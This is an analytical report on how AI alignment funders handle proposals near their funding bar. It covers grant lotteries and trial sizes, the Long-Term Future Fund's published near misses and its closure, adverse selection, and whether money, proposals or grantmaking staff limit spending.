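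People may not accept a lottery. Barnett (2016) argued in *Funding by Lottery* that lotteries have spread slowly because agency staff and politicians find them unpalatable. Applicants are more accepting, at least for small, risky grants. In Liu and colleagues' survey, 63% accepted the lottery for Explorer Grants, but only 40% would accept one for other types of grant. Support was 78% among past winners and 44% among those whose applications the panel had declined. Only 39% of those invited replied, and winners were the most likely to do so, so these figures may overstate support. At the Volkswagen Foundation, some jury members had reservations at first, but all of them came to accept the lottery, and no applicants complained.

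Alignment funders also have to worry that some projects could do harm, for instance by making AI systems more capable or publishing a new way to attack them. A lottery adds little risk if staff first remove those proposals and admit only projects they would be content to fund. But someone has to read every proposal carefully enough to notice the danger, so a lottery won't save as much work as a funder short of evaluators might hope.

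### How many projects a trial needs

The size of a trial depends mainly on *d*, the difference between the two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation of results among similar projects. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 sets the 5% level and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance. The 2 is there because chance affects the results of both groups.

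| Difference to detect (*d*) | Projects per group | Near misses in the draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 | 786 |
| 0.3 | 174 | 348 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 40 |

A funder with 40 near misses and money for half of them could detect a difference between winners and losers only if it were at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which means the average winner would have to do better than about four-fifths of the losers. A trial that found no difference could still have missed a substantial effect. A single British Academy round, with 244 winners and nearly 500 losers, could detect a difference as small as about 0.22 standard deviations.

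Even an effect size of 0.3 is large when results vary as much as they do in research. Among NIH grants with similar scores, it would be a difference of about 180 citations, more than half of what the average grant produced. Using percentiles or logarithms would reduce the variation but also hide some of the difference between a good project and a breakthrough.

Detecting a difference of 0.5 takes 110 projects per group instead of 63 if four experts rate each project's results with a reliability of 0.57, the figure for four Norwegian reviewers. If 30% of the losers get equivalent grants elsewhere, the measured difference shrinks to 70% of the full effect, which roughly doubles the number of projects needed.

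*Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2024) works through a possible trial comparing a lottery with a panel's choices at a large UK health research programme. The trial would need 132 funded projects per group to detect a difference of 0.4 with 90% power. Finding enough applications would take 7.3 years, and the results for patients would not be available until about year 17, which is longer than an alignment funder can wait to decide how to spend its money.

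However, a lottery needs far fewer projects to show whether grants make the work happen at all. If 90% of winners carry out their projects and only 40% of losers do, about 13 projects per group are enough to detect the difference by the standard formula. A few dozen near misses can therefore answer that question, but not whether the resulting research is slightly better or worse.

### A trial for an alignment funder

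Suppose an alignment funder has 40 near-miss proposals for $100,000 each, and $2 million to spend on them. Its call for proposals states that it may draw lots. After the usual review, it funds its clear favourites and removes anything worthless or dangerous. A proposal enters the draw if its plausible ranks span the funding bar, as in the Swiss method. Each team can enter only once, because two projects by the same people would tend to succeed or fail together.

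Staff then match the proposals into 20 pairs of similar score and subject and toss a coin to decide which proposal in each pair gets funded. The matching stops one group from getting most of the stronger proposals by chance. The losers can still look for money elsewhere, and everyone agrees beforehand to answer follow-up questions.

After a year, the funder asks all 40 teams whether the work went ahead, on what scale, who paid for it, and whether the lead researcher still works on alignment. After three years, independent experts rate the results of all 40 projects and 20 of the clear favourites without knowing which group each belongs to, and any project that never happened scores zero.

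The funder should decide in advance what it would do with the answers.

| Finding after a year | Change for the next round |
|---|---|
| Few losers went ahead | Fund more near misses, if reviewers still rate them well |
| Most went ahead with other funders' money | Leave similar proposals to those funders |
| Most went ahead without a grant | Offer smaller grants, or none |

With only 20 losers, the share that went ahead would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so only a lopsided result should change the policy. The ratings after three years could reveal a sharp drop in quality below the bar but not a gradual one. Detecting a difference of 0.3 between winners and losers would take about nine rounds of this size, or several funders running the same trial and pooling their results, as Stafford and colleagues recommend.

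The trial would cost little beyond staff time and the experts' fees, because the funder would have spent the $2 million anyway. If the 40 proposals are close in quality, the funder also loses little by not picking the 20 with the highest scores.

### Cheaper ways to check the near misses

A funder that can't run a trial could have its proposals scored again by reviewers who don't know the original decisions. AISI's Alignment Project funded 60 projects and rejected 41 finalists, so getting four new reviews of each would require 404 reviews. That would be enough to detect a gap of a little under 0.6 standard deviations between the new scores of the funded and rejected proposals, and it would take months.

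Reviewer consistency varies, so each funder would do well to measure its own. Clarke, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *A randomized trial of fellowships for early career researchers*, had two Australian panels judge the same 60 applications and found high reliability, although Graves and colleagues had found much less consistency at the same agency. Re-scoring can reveal good proposals that the first reviewers missed, but it can't show how the research would have turned out.

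Following up rejected applicants is cheaper still. It can answer most of the one-year questions without a lottery, because nearly all funded projects go ahead and the uncertainty is about the rejected ones. It is much less reliable for comparing the quality of funded and rejected work, because the funder picked the proposals it thought better, and the rejected researchers who carry on may not be typical of all those rejected, as RoRI warned.

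Statistical adjustment can reduce this bias but may not remove it completely. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* weighted British applicants so that the successful and unsuccessful groups had similar recorded characteristics. The successful applicants later received more research income but had no more publications or citations. That agrees with the Dutch study of early-career grants. But if the groups also differed in ways the records didn't capture, the true effect could be larger or smaller than the estimate.

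A funder with a few dozen near misses should probably start by re-scoring them and following up on them. A lottery becomes worthwhile when the funder has money for some of them but not all. If staff choose which ones to fund, they will probably pick the most promising, and the results will make additional funding look more valuable than it is.

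## What has the Long-Term Future Fund shown of the proposals it narrowly rejected?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) probably did more than any other alignment funder to show donors the proposals it narrowly rejected. Between August 2023 and November 2024, it published three lists of proposals near its funding bar, with the cost of each proposal. The fund closed in August 2026.

The Long-Term Future Fund paid for work meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, which in its last years was mostly work on AI risk. EA Funds, the group of charitable funds it belonged to, reported in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) that the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. About a quarter of that money, roughly $9.1 million, went to the 263 grants it made between March 2022 and March 2023, an average of about $34,600 each.

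### A bar that moved with the money

The Long-Term Future Fund awarded a grant if an application's average score, on a scale from −5 to +5, cleared the threshold. The fund published its thresholds up to August 2023. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened after that.

| Period | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | 2.0 |
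| November 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 |
| August 2023 | 2.9 |
| About September 2023 | Its peak |
| By June 2024 | Back to about 2.5 |

If managers scored consistently, a proposal that scored 2.7 would have cleared the fund's bar for a grant in July 2023, fallen short in August and cleared it again the following June. Zhang and colleagues attribute the first rise in the bar to a fall in the money available to the whole field, and the later rises to a shortage of cash at the fund itself. In mid-2023 the fund put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that had cleared its bar.

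The fund also tried not to carry money over between years. After a windfall, it would normally have lowered its bar or sought more applicants, whereas Open Philanthropy tried to make the best grants it could over decades. So a donation to the LTFF was unusually likely to fund the kind of proposal the LTFF had just turned down.

### What each extra million would have bought

In August 2023 the fund wanted to raise $5 million for the next six months and had roughly $1 million in reserves and promises. To show donors what their money would add, Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, ranked the previous six months' applications by average score. He then grouped them by how much money the fund would need to reach them if it funded the highest-scoring applications first. Parikh and Linch Zhang, another fund manager, drew applications at random from each group, and Zhang altered and blended them into fictional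 examples.

| Raised over six months | Bar | Some of what the fund would add at this level |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | A year for a highly recommended computer science PhD to look for new ways advanced models fail ($55,000); a four-month fellowship for a vital contractor at a leading AI safety institution ($40,000) |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | A year for a machine learning PhD to develop a new way of interpreting models ($120,000); four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
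| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000); a Spanish translation of a blog series on AI ($15,000) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year of theoretical alignment research by someone whose earlier grant had produced no substantial results ($85,000); a project management workshop ($10,000) |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | A master's degree in conflict and security, with a focus on AI ($75,000); travel to present an alignment paper that the managers did not think especially useful ($2,000) |

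This is a rough supply curve, with the bar as a proxy for value per dollar. Lowering the bar from 2.5 to 2.0 would have let in another $2.5 million of proposals every six months, an increase of 50%. The fund's past grants suggest a similar number of proposals in that range, since a bar of 2.5 would have ruled out 28% of those it made earlier in 2022.

Before November 2022, with its bar at 2.0, the fund had never spent as much as $7.5 million in six months because too few applications met that bar. By August 2023, it had received enough good applications to spend that much at the same bar, but it didn't have the money.

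The examples get less impressive further down the table, though not at every step. The $1 million tier also included four months' support for a former research manager with a repetitive strain injury, who would explore a career in independent research, possibly on whether digital minds can have experiences. The $10 million tier included six months' support for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research at a notable institution. Many readers would have ranked the second proposal above the first. The managers, however, knew how able each applicant was and how well the applicant suited the project. The Long-Term Future Fund acknowledged that both factors heavily influenced its decisions and that the examples included little information about either.

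Zhang also described a common kind of borderline applicant, a student or recent graduate of a top university who wants six to twelve months' pay for a research project. The applicant seems committed and above average but not exceptional, and has a mentor who is excited about the project, though the fund's managers aren't. Zhang thought the median application like this would fall a bit below 2.5 and just above 2.0. At this level, extra money was buying a chance that the applicant would turn out to be a good researcher, more than the proposed research itself.

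### Why the list gives no rate of return

The scores don't measure value per dollar. Managers generally tried to judge how likely a grant was to deserve funding at the current bar, and they took less care over applications that were clearly above or below it. They explicitly estimated cost-effectiveness for perhaps 5% to 20% of grants. One manager usually pictured a grant that was only just worth making and, if a proposal cost three times as much, asked whether it would do more good than three such grants. This is a sensible way to decide whether a proposal clears the bar, but it doesn't record how far above or below the bar the proposal is.

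Most applications in the August exercise came from months when the bar was 2.5, so the scores were probably most careful around 2.5 and rougher near 2.9 and 2.0. They were likely roughest at the very top, where a donor would most want precision if a few projects produce most of the value.

Readers also can't tell from the gaps between scores how much the proposals differ in value. Lowering the bar from 2.5 to 2.0 would halve the marginal return if value per dollar doubled with every half point, but would reduce it by only 9% if value per dollar rose by a tenth with every half point. The fund's list fits both assumptions equally well.

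### The lists of 2023 and 2024

By November 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had a better idea of how much it could spend each month, so it could say more precisely what the next donation would fund. It published *Hypothetical grants that the Long-Term Future Fund narrowly rejected*, a list of ten examples, each a blend of one to three applications from the previous three months. In one example, a software engineer with seven years' experience wanted $50,000 to spend six months moving into technical AI safety. In another, the applicant wanted $100,000 to finish a PhD on how an AI system can learn the wrong goal when its trainers see only part of what it does. A third applicant wanted $50,000 to build lie detectors for language models. This applicant had done fairly successful work on a smaller LTFF grant, though not in the top 5% of the previous year's results.

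Six of the ten examples involved technical alignment work or training for it. Five of those six gave a duration, and together they would have paid for 47 months of work for $337,000, or about $86,000 a year. At that price, another $1 million would have bought nearly 12 years of one person's time. (The amounts are fictionalised too, so this is only a rough guide.)

In November 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund published a third list, *The Grant Decision Boundary*, which mixed proposals it had narrowly accepted with others it had narrowly rejected.

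| | November 2023 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 10, all rejected | 9, some accepted and some rejected |
| Total cost | $467,000 | $566,000 |
| Median cost | $35,000 | $50,000 |
| Technical AI safety | 6 | 4 |
| Largest | A year of independent alignment research ($130,000) | Three years of a PhD on predicting AI behaviour ($175,000) |

The applicants on the later list look more accomplished. Most had published research, and none was simply asking for time to change careers. But the list is weak evidence that the fund's near misses had improved, because it includes accepted proposals and its details are unreliable. In three of the nine examples, someone had grown a group from exactly 20 members, to more than 150, 200 and 250 respectively. Details like these presumably come from the anonymising, so a donor can't learn much from them about the real applicants.

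A reader of the 2024 list complained that it didn't show which proposals had passed. The same problem had come up a year earlier, when someone suggested that the fund publish examples from just above the bar. A commenter, apparently one of the fund's managers, replied that these would look much the same. The commenter didn't think there was a "sharp drop-off in quality around the funding bar", though there had been one in the past.

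Almost any fund could make the first half of that remark, because proposals just above and just below a bar nearly always look alike. The second half is more informative, because a sharp drop suggests that a fund has run out of good proposals. The LTFF seems to have been closer to that point in 2022, but the drop could also have come from how managers scored. If they gave low scores to anything they were sure to reject, regardless of its quality, scores would drop sharply even if quality didn't.

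After donations recovered, the fund lowered its bar, and in 2024 Zhang and colleagues advised donors to treat the November 2023 list of near misses as examples of what the fund would now narrowly accept. This is the best evidence that those proposals were rejected for lack of money. The fund had already described them as good enough to pay for when it couldn't afford them.

### How far a donor can trust the examples

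All three lists were appeals for donations. In 2023 Open Philanthropy was adding $2 to every $1 that others gave, up to $3.5 million, so the fund had a strong reason to make its marginal grants look attractive. The selection also became less neutral that year. The August examples were drawn at random within each tier, but in November Parikh picked a few of the most promising rejections and warned readers that they weren't typical.

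On the other hand, a fund that only wanted to impress donors would probably not have mentioned the researcher whose first grant had achieved little, or the conference paper its own managers thought unimportant. The Long-Term Future Fund also asked people not to donate if they knew of a better use for the money. This makes it more likely that the lists show what the managers really thought of their borderline proposals, though their judgments could still be wrong.

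To find that out, somebody would have to compare what the borderline projects produced. The fictional examples can't help, because readers can't look up what happened to the people behind them. Zhang and colleagues report results for some real grants, but they chose ones they found interesting and that covered a wide range of the fund's work. For example, the fund paid $1,500 for computing time, which led to a published study showing that models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks don't automatically follow them on hard ones. That is excellent value, but it is little evidence of what the average $1,500 spent near the funding bar achieves.

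Even the successes are hard to judge. One $40,000 grant supported early work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for identifying the concepts a model represents internally. Zhang considered the work on this technique by independent researchers and Anthropic among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who read a draft objected strongly that Anthropic's version, published about the same time, was much more valuable, and that the independent work hadn't established enough for others to build on. Zhang found the objection plausible but lacked the technical expertise to decide whether it was right.

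At least one of the real grants was close to the funding bar. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a group that maintains about 15 websites and other projects for people interested in AI safety, asked for $99,330. The manager who led the review strongly supported it. Two others who examined it closely weren't convinced. They worried that the group was taking on too many projects and that poor websites might put newcomers off. The managers voted, and the grant passed.

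The fund generally leaned towards funding a proposal when one manager was very excited about it and the others were neutral, because it expected most of its impact to come from a few big successes. It thought one person's enthusiasm was a better way to find them than a lukewarm consensus. Wang's "golden ticket" results give some reason to doubt this, though citation percentiles are a poor measure of rare breakthroughs.

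The changes in the threshold make a better test possible. The fund paid for proposals scoring between 2.0 and 2.5 until November 2022, then mostly refused them for at least a year and a half. If it made its grants at a steady rate, it funded about 50 such proposals between March and October 2022. Comparing those applicants with people who got the same scores a year later and were refused would show how much difference the grants made. Comparing them with the fund's higher-scoring grants from 2022 would show how quickly quality fell as scores approached the threshold. With 50 projects in each group, either comparison could detect a difference of a little over half a standard deviation. The first would be less reliable, because the AI safety job market changed between the two years and the managers' scoring may have changed too.

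### Rejections for reasons that donors can't see

Some proposals that look good are rejected for reasons that have little to do with their rank. A donor who seeks out projects that other funders have passed over may therefore fund projects that are worse than they look, a problem called *adverse selection*. Zhang describes several anonymised cases in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023).

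One academic claimed to be starting a new line of research, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that it was a common one. Another applicant wrote a convincing proposal but had produced nothing with an earlier grant and hadn't explained why. In other cases, checks found credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data or harm to colleagues. Some applicants described their proposals as safety research, but the managers couldn't see how the proposals differed from ordinary work on making AI more capable.

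The fund seldom published such reasons, because they might involve confidential information and because the risk of public criticism might deter people from applying. As a result, other donors often didn't know the reasons, and many of the projects Zhang describes later found money elsewhere. Several donors told one LTFF manager that they had funded a project because they were confident the LTFF would fund it and they could do so faster. In several of those cases, the LTFF had already rejected the project.

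Suppose a donor finds 20 projects rejected by the LTFF that each look worth 5 units. If the LTFF turned down 15 of them for lack of money and the other five because it knew they would fail, their average value is only 3.75 units. A donor who gives to the LTFF instead funds only the 15, because its managers know which five would fail. So the value of extra money depends on who spends it. The published near misses indicate what the LTFF could have done with more money, but they are a poor guide to what a new funder would find among its rejections.

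The number of funders also affects which projects get funded. If five funders independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of missing the danger, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will fund it. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. But having several independent funders also makes good projects more likely to be funded. If each has a 50% chance of recognising an unusual but excellent proposal, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five will fund it. Funders who share their assessments will fund fewer harmful projects, but they will also tend to make the same mistakes.

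Readers of Zhang's post disagreed about which of these risks is worse. Austin, of the funding platform Manifund, compared this kind of grantmaking to investing in very young companies, where missing one huge success is worse than backing 99 failures. Jeff Kaufman replied that an investor can lose only the money invested, while a bad grant can do harm, for instance by paying for outreach that puts people off. Austin answered with two hypothetical sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth 1,000 units, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing, so funding them all gains 600 units. In the second, two are worth 1,000 each, three do 1,000 units of harm each and the rest do nothing, so funding them all loses 1,000. Austin's intuition was that the real world is more like the first, but neither Austin nor Kaufman had data to settle the question.

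Sharing information privately would help, and the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had been doing so for about a year. A commenter called Yellow thought this could be worse than a public statement, because a negative judgement could follow applicants from funder to funder without their knowledge. Too much caution also has drawbacks. Zhang once investigated minor worries about an applicant, none of which came true, and then learned that another funder had already paid the applicant, apparently without the same checks.

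Zhang chose the cases partly because they were interesting, and stressed that the LTFF rejected most projects simply because it didn't expect the results to justify the cost. In 2024 the fund also raised its bar for work on the internal mechanisms of AI models, because other funders and employers had become more interested in that work. A rejected proposal in that field might therefore have been better than an accepted one in another, and also more likely to get funded elsewhere.

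### From a queue of applicants to an unspent balance

The fund's staffing hadn't kept up with applications, which rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. Asya Bergal, the outgoing chair, admitted in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the fund had failed to stay fast and reliable as it grew, but saw no particular reason to think its decisions had become worse.

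The delays in 2025 had a different cause. Nicole S and Parikh announced in *EA Funds' Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June* (2025) that the fund would process no new grant recommendations for two months while EA Funds merged into the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), many of the grants the managers most wanted to make were also the hardest for the Centre to make legally, such as grants to individuals, companies or projects close to politics. Parikh found that over time this affected which grants seemed worth considering at all. Proposals ruled out this way would never have appeared among the near misses.

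Parikh's other two main reasons for closing were that several other funders now made many grants in the same areas and that the managers had found work that seemed more valuable. Parikh didn't think a shortage of evaluation time was the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well, and thought the field's ability to notice important ideas overlooked by others mattered more.

The fund wasn't short of money this time. It closed with about $3.7 million, more than a year's spending at its recent rate. Parikh said one advantage of the closing plan was that the managers wouldn't have to lower their bar much to spend the balance. In August 2023 they could easily have spent that much without lowering the bar at all, because they had $5 million of proposals that scored above 2.5 for a single six-month period. One likely reason for the change is that by 2026 many of the best small proposals were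 getting money elsewhere.

About $0.9 million of the balance will help start the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team and will mostly make grants below $150,000. Parikh chose not to pass on the LTFF's name because its record mainly reflected the judgement of particular people. Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors and had relied on the LTFF since 2023, similarly decided in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that it couldn't rely on its assessment of the old fund to judge the new one. The near misses also reflect one group of managers' idea of a borderline proposal, and another group might consider quite different applicants borderline.

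The remaining $2.8 million will go to existing applicants and other projects, largely through Lightcone Commons. Almost every application that LTFF applicants agreed to share is now in the Lightcone pool, where new evaluators will rank it. This is close to the second review that would show how reliable the first was, although some of the evaluators are LTFF managers. If Lightcone compared the new rankings with the LTFF's scores, donors could see whether other evaluators agree with the LTFF about which proposals deserved funding.

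## What limits the larger alignment funders: money, good proposals or staff?

The Long-Term Future Fund put good grants on hold for lack of cash, then closed three years later with money unspent. Larger funders have also changed what they say limits them. Before 2023, grantmakers mostly complained of too few people and projects. In July 2023 the complaint was too little money, and by 2026 it was too few grantmakers.

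### After FTX

Money became scarce largely because of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders gave heavily to AI safety until it collapsed in November 2022. According to one reply to Wentworth's *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, FTX had a lot of money and a low bar for funding, so many projects started and many people joined the field. When it failed, it left promised grants unpaid, and some organisations didn't dare spend what they had already received in case creditors reclaimed it. Funders who opened rounds some months later got far more applications than they could handle. The shortage Wentworth reported therefore arose partly because FTX's money had drawn in people who now needed salaries.

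Someone at FAR, a research organisation, replied that it could definitely use more funding. It would still rather hire a researcher who met its standard than have that person take a well-paid job and donate, but the two options had become much closer.

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was called until late 2025, fit the pattern less well. By another commenter's count, it made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, averaging about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135, averaging $38,000. If Open Philanthropy's staff were right that they had too few grantmakers, it could pay for more grants than it could assess, while the smaller fund had the opposite problem. But Open Philanthropy had also raised its bar after FTX collapsed, because the field as a whole had less money, and a third commenter thought this suggested it was short of money. These accounts could both be true, because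 a funder that expects to need its money later may set a high bar and still lack the staff to find everything that clears it.

### A search that found little

A critic complained that Open Philanthropy gave surprisingly little to technical AI safety work and seemed to have about one full-time grantmaker for it. Peter Favaloro, who made grants in that area, replied a few months before the organisation's 2025 call for proposals. He agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back its spending for a year or two, but said that when the team tried to find out what it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants there were.

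This suggests that good projects were scarce as well as staff. However, requiring projects to be both "excellent" and "shovel-ready" would exclude a strong researcher with a half-formed plan, or one who had never thought of working on AI safety. A team with too few people to assess proposals would also struggle to search for projects nobody has proposed. Favaloro didn't describe the search or count the results, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the remark.

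Open Philanthropy searched more widely in its 2025 call, which listed 21 research areas and invited requests for $50,000 to $5 million. It expected to spend about $40 million in five months. If excellent projects had been rare, the team would probably have struggled to spend the money.

### Three times the staff, three times the grants

It didn't struggle, by its own account. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Jake Mendel (2025) reported that the technical team had made $40 million of grants in 2024 and would make over $140 million in 2025. These totals cover all the team's grants, so they don't show how much came through the call. The team's headcount had tripled in a year, to three grant investigators. Mendel added that the team thought its impact per dollar had stayed about the same and that it had roughly tripled both its best and its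 marginal grants.

That would be strong evidence of a staff shortage. In the heavy-tailed pool, with a review reliability of 0.4, if a funder that can assess every proposal expands from the top tenth to the top three-tenths, the average value of its grants falls from 11.4 units to 6.8, or by 40%. But if a funder's only grantmaker has time to assess just a third of the opportunities, more or less at random, hiring two more lets the funder assess them all and triple its spending without lowering the average.

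A lot depends on whether impact per dollar held steady, and Mendel offers no measurements. Most of the 2025 grants were less than a year old. In 2019, Coefficient granted $250,000 to a student side project whose first cohort had five fellows. The grant looks excellent now because the project became MATS, which trains around 100 researchers at a time, but nobody could have known that in 2020. The claim that impact per dollar held steady must therefore rest mostly on the team's forecasts, and Mendel was using it to recruit new colleagues.

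Measuring outcomes later wouldn't settle the matter either. If results vary as much as they do in the heavy-tailed pool, a comparison would need nearly 300 grants from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting even a 40% fall in average results. At the 2022 average of $1.3 million per grant, $40 million pays for about 30 grants.

The amount of assessment behind the spending also depends on the mix of grants. Ben Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, mentions that Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. If the technical team's total includes this grant, the grant is about a quarter of that total. Expanding a group the funder already knows is a sensible use of money, but it takes much less new assessment than finding 50 good small projects.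 Applicants may also have improved between 2024 and 2025, which would hide a fall in standards. Coefficient may also have hired more people because it had already decided to spend more, in which case staff and spending would rise together whatever the constraint was.

Comparing research areas would avoid some of these problems. Another Coefficient grantmaker commented under Mendel's post that without Mendel, the team would have made fewer and weaker grants in theory and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If staff were the constraint, the number of good grants should have grown faster in those two areas than in areas that gained no specialist. Experts from outside Coefficient could rate a sample of grants from both groups and both years, without knowing which was which. The numbers would still be small, but the ratings wouldn't depend on the team's own opinion.

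### Proposals that nobody had time to assess

Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient after two and a half years, gives more direct testimony in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026). Hazell regularly saw Coefficient reject or delay proposals that were plausibly above its bar, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Hazell worked on AI governance and policy, so technical alignment may have been different. Hazell also encourages people to become grantmakers in the article, and was about to join another funder.

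"Plausibly above the bar" is probably as much as anyone could say about these proposals. They had made a good first impression, but unlike near misses in the usual sense, they hadn't been fully reviewed and found to fall just short. Closer review would have shown some to be excellent and others to be seriously flawed, so their average value could be well below what the first impression suggested.

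Hazell estimated, with low confidence, that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time, and expected them to direct more than $1 billion in 2026. That averages at least $17 million to $33 million per person. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser estimated that a new hire would move over $30 million in the first year, which is toward the high end of that range but not unreasonable.

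The amount of money a grantmaker moves is a poor measure of the value they add. Muehlhauser says that without the grantmaker, the money would usually wait another year. If a dollar does 10% less good next year than this year, delaying $30 million by a year is equivalent to losing $3 million, which is still enough to pay many salaries. The loss is much greater if AI research is about to become fully automated, because some of the delayed work would then come too late. Muehlhauser says many staff at leading AI companies expect full automation within a year or two.

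A commenter asked Muehlhauser why Coefficient didn't assess grants less rigorously instead of hiring. An invented example shows what the answer depends on. A funder has 100 equally expensive proposals, of which 40 are worth 9 units each and 60 are bad. The money for each grant would produce 3 units if spent elsewhere. Staff have 100 weeks to assess the proposals. They always judge a proposal correctly if they spend two weeks on it, and are right 80% of the time if they spend one.

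| Review | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded | Net gain if bad projects produce nothing | Net gain if each does 5 units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (50 examined) | 20 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Quick (100 examined) | 32 | 12 | 156 | 96 |
| None (all funded) | 40 | 60 | 60 | −240 |

This funder is right to move slowly and want more staff if bad grants do real damage. If they only waste money, it should move faster, and it is causing part of its own staff shortage. Two grantmakers who agree about the quality of the proposals could therefore disagree about whether staff are scarce, because one worries more about harm. One commenter had the impression that AI safety funders had already become less rigorous than they were a year earlier.

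### Organisations that could already use the money

In his challenge to Muehlhauser, Scott Alexander named Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell as groups that could each use another $10 million. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of them, most within the past year, though perhaps less than they could use.

Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people part-time for a month or two (sometimes including him) to distribute millions of dollars, largely to groups like these. He argued that Coefficient should be able to do the same if this works, and that somebody should tell the fund to stop if it's harmful. Muehlhauser answered that Coefficient already funded many of the fund's grantees, and that their funding gaps probably had the same four causes as other good groups' gaps. In some other cases he had specific information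 that made him doubtful, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time would have decided differently.

One of those causes, a group's wish not to depend on Coefficient, got too little attention. Muehlhauser said that money from other sources was scarcer than Coefficient's. Suppose an organisation will take at most 80% of its budget from Coefficient. Each dollar it raises elsewhere then lets it accept up to four more from Coefficient. A field of such organisations can be short of money even when its largest funder has plenty. A new donor could do a lot of good without much staff, because Coefficient has already vetted the organisations.

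Muehlhauser also expected most of the new hires' time, at least on his own team, to go into strategy and active grantmaking. A commenter thought Coefficient's situation was closest to having lots of money and few strong applicants. In that case, the commenter argued, hiring makes sense only if grantmakers can create good projects, and nobody had published much evidence that they can. Muehlhauser had conceded that founders were scarce too, but he thought extra staff time could find more of them.

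Hazell and Muehlhauser are therefore describing somewhat different problems. If good proposals exist but nobody has read them, funders lack staff to evaluate them, and the rejection pile contains valuable work. If the good proposals don't exist yet, funders at least partly lack people and projects to fund. More staff might help with that, but the rejection pile may contain very little of value.

### More than 1,500 applicants for grantmaking jobs

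In May 2026, Coefficient extended the application deadline for its grantmaker jobs because too few people had applied. A rejected candidate later posted an email from Coefficient that mentioned over 1,500 applications. Several commenters took this as proof that there was no shortage, but the number of applications is no better as proof than a grant round's acceptance rate, since most of the 1,500 may have been unsuitable.

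Still, the high hiring bar is hard to reconcile with the claims about what each hire is worth. If leaving a post empty delays $30 million of good grants, a slightly weaker candidate should be well worth hiring. Muehlhauser replied that managers' time was scarce too, and commenters suggested hiring more managers. Mendel expected the technical team to lower its bar slightly but thought that lowering it a lot would do diffuse long-term harm, and admitted that the team might be making the wrong trade-off. If Coefficient is right about the harm, it is short of people it would trust with tens of millions of dollars, and that shortage will be slow to fix.

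Another commenter doubted that the field needed more grantmakers. The commenter assumed that there were 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety and 50 grantmakers, which meant only 28 workers for each grantmaker, and pointed out that many of the 1,400 worked for companies or governments and needed no grant. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the relevant number was how many people could be working on safety if somebody funded them. The commenter objected that this number could include almost anyone.

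### The 41 finalists who lost

The UK's Alignment Project gives clearer evidence about money, because its budget grew during a single round, from a little over £15 million at its start in July 2025 to £27 million by the end. AISI received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the 60 winners came from fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

The average grant was about £450,000. At that price, the original £15 million would have covered about 33 projects, and the additional £12 million paid for the other 27. OpenAI's £5.6 million would account for about 12 of those 27. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, OpenAI said that its money would not influence which projects AISI chose and would only increase the number of vetted teams AISI could support. If so, AISI had some two dozen proposals that it thought worth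 funding but couldn't have afforded at first, which suggests that it was short of money.

It's less clear whether money was also short for proposals ranked below the 60th. If the 41 losing finalists had asked for the same average amount as the winners, funding them all would have taken another £18 million. AISI first described the £27 million as money available, but later wrote that it had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects. If it spent everything, at least some of the 41 probably lost for lack of money. But if the panel judged most of them not worth funding, more money would have made little difference.

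AISI could largely settle this by publishing the rejected finalists' scores, the sums they requested and the reasons for refusing them, none of which it has released. Even a count of those that met the quality standard and lost only on rank would help. The case for a bigger budget would be strong if 30 of the 41 had done so, and weak if only five had. AISI could also ask all 41 whether they found money elsewhere, since several of the coalition's funders make their own grants and some of the projects may have gone ahead anyway.

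The published figures don't show why AISI shortlisted only 101 proposals. Its staff may have been unable to coach any more teams. In that case, the proposals just below the shortlist cutoff would have failed for lack of staff, even though those just below the final cutoff failed for lack of money. Alternatively, AISI may have found only 101 proposals worth developing.

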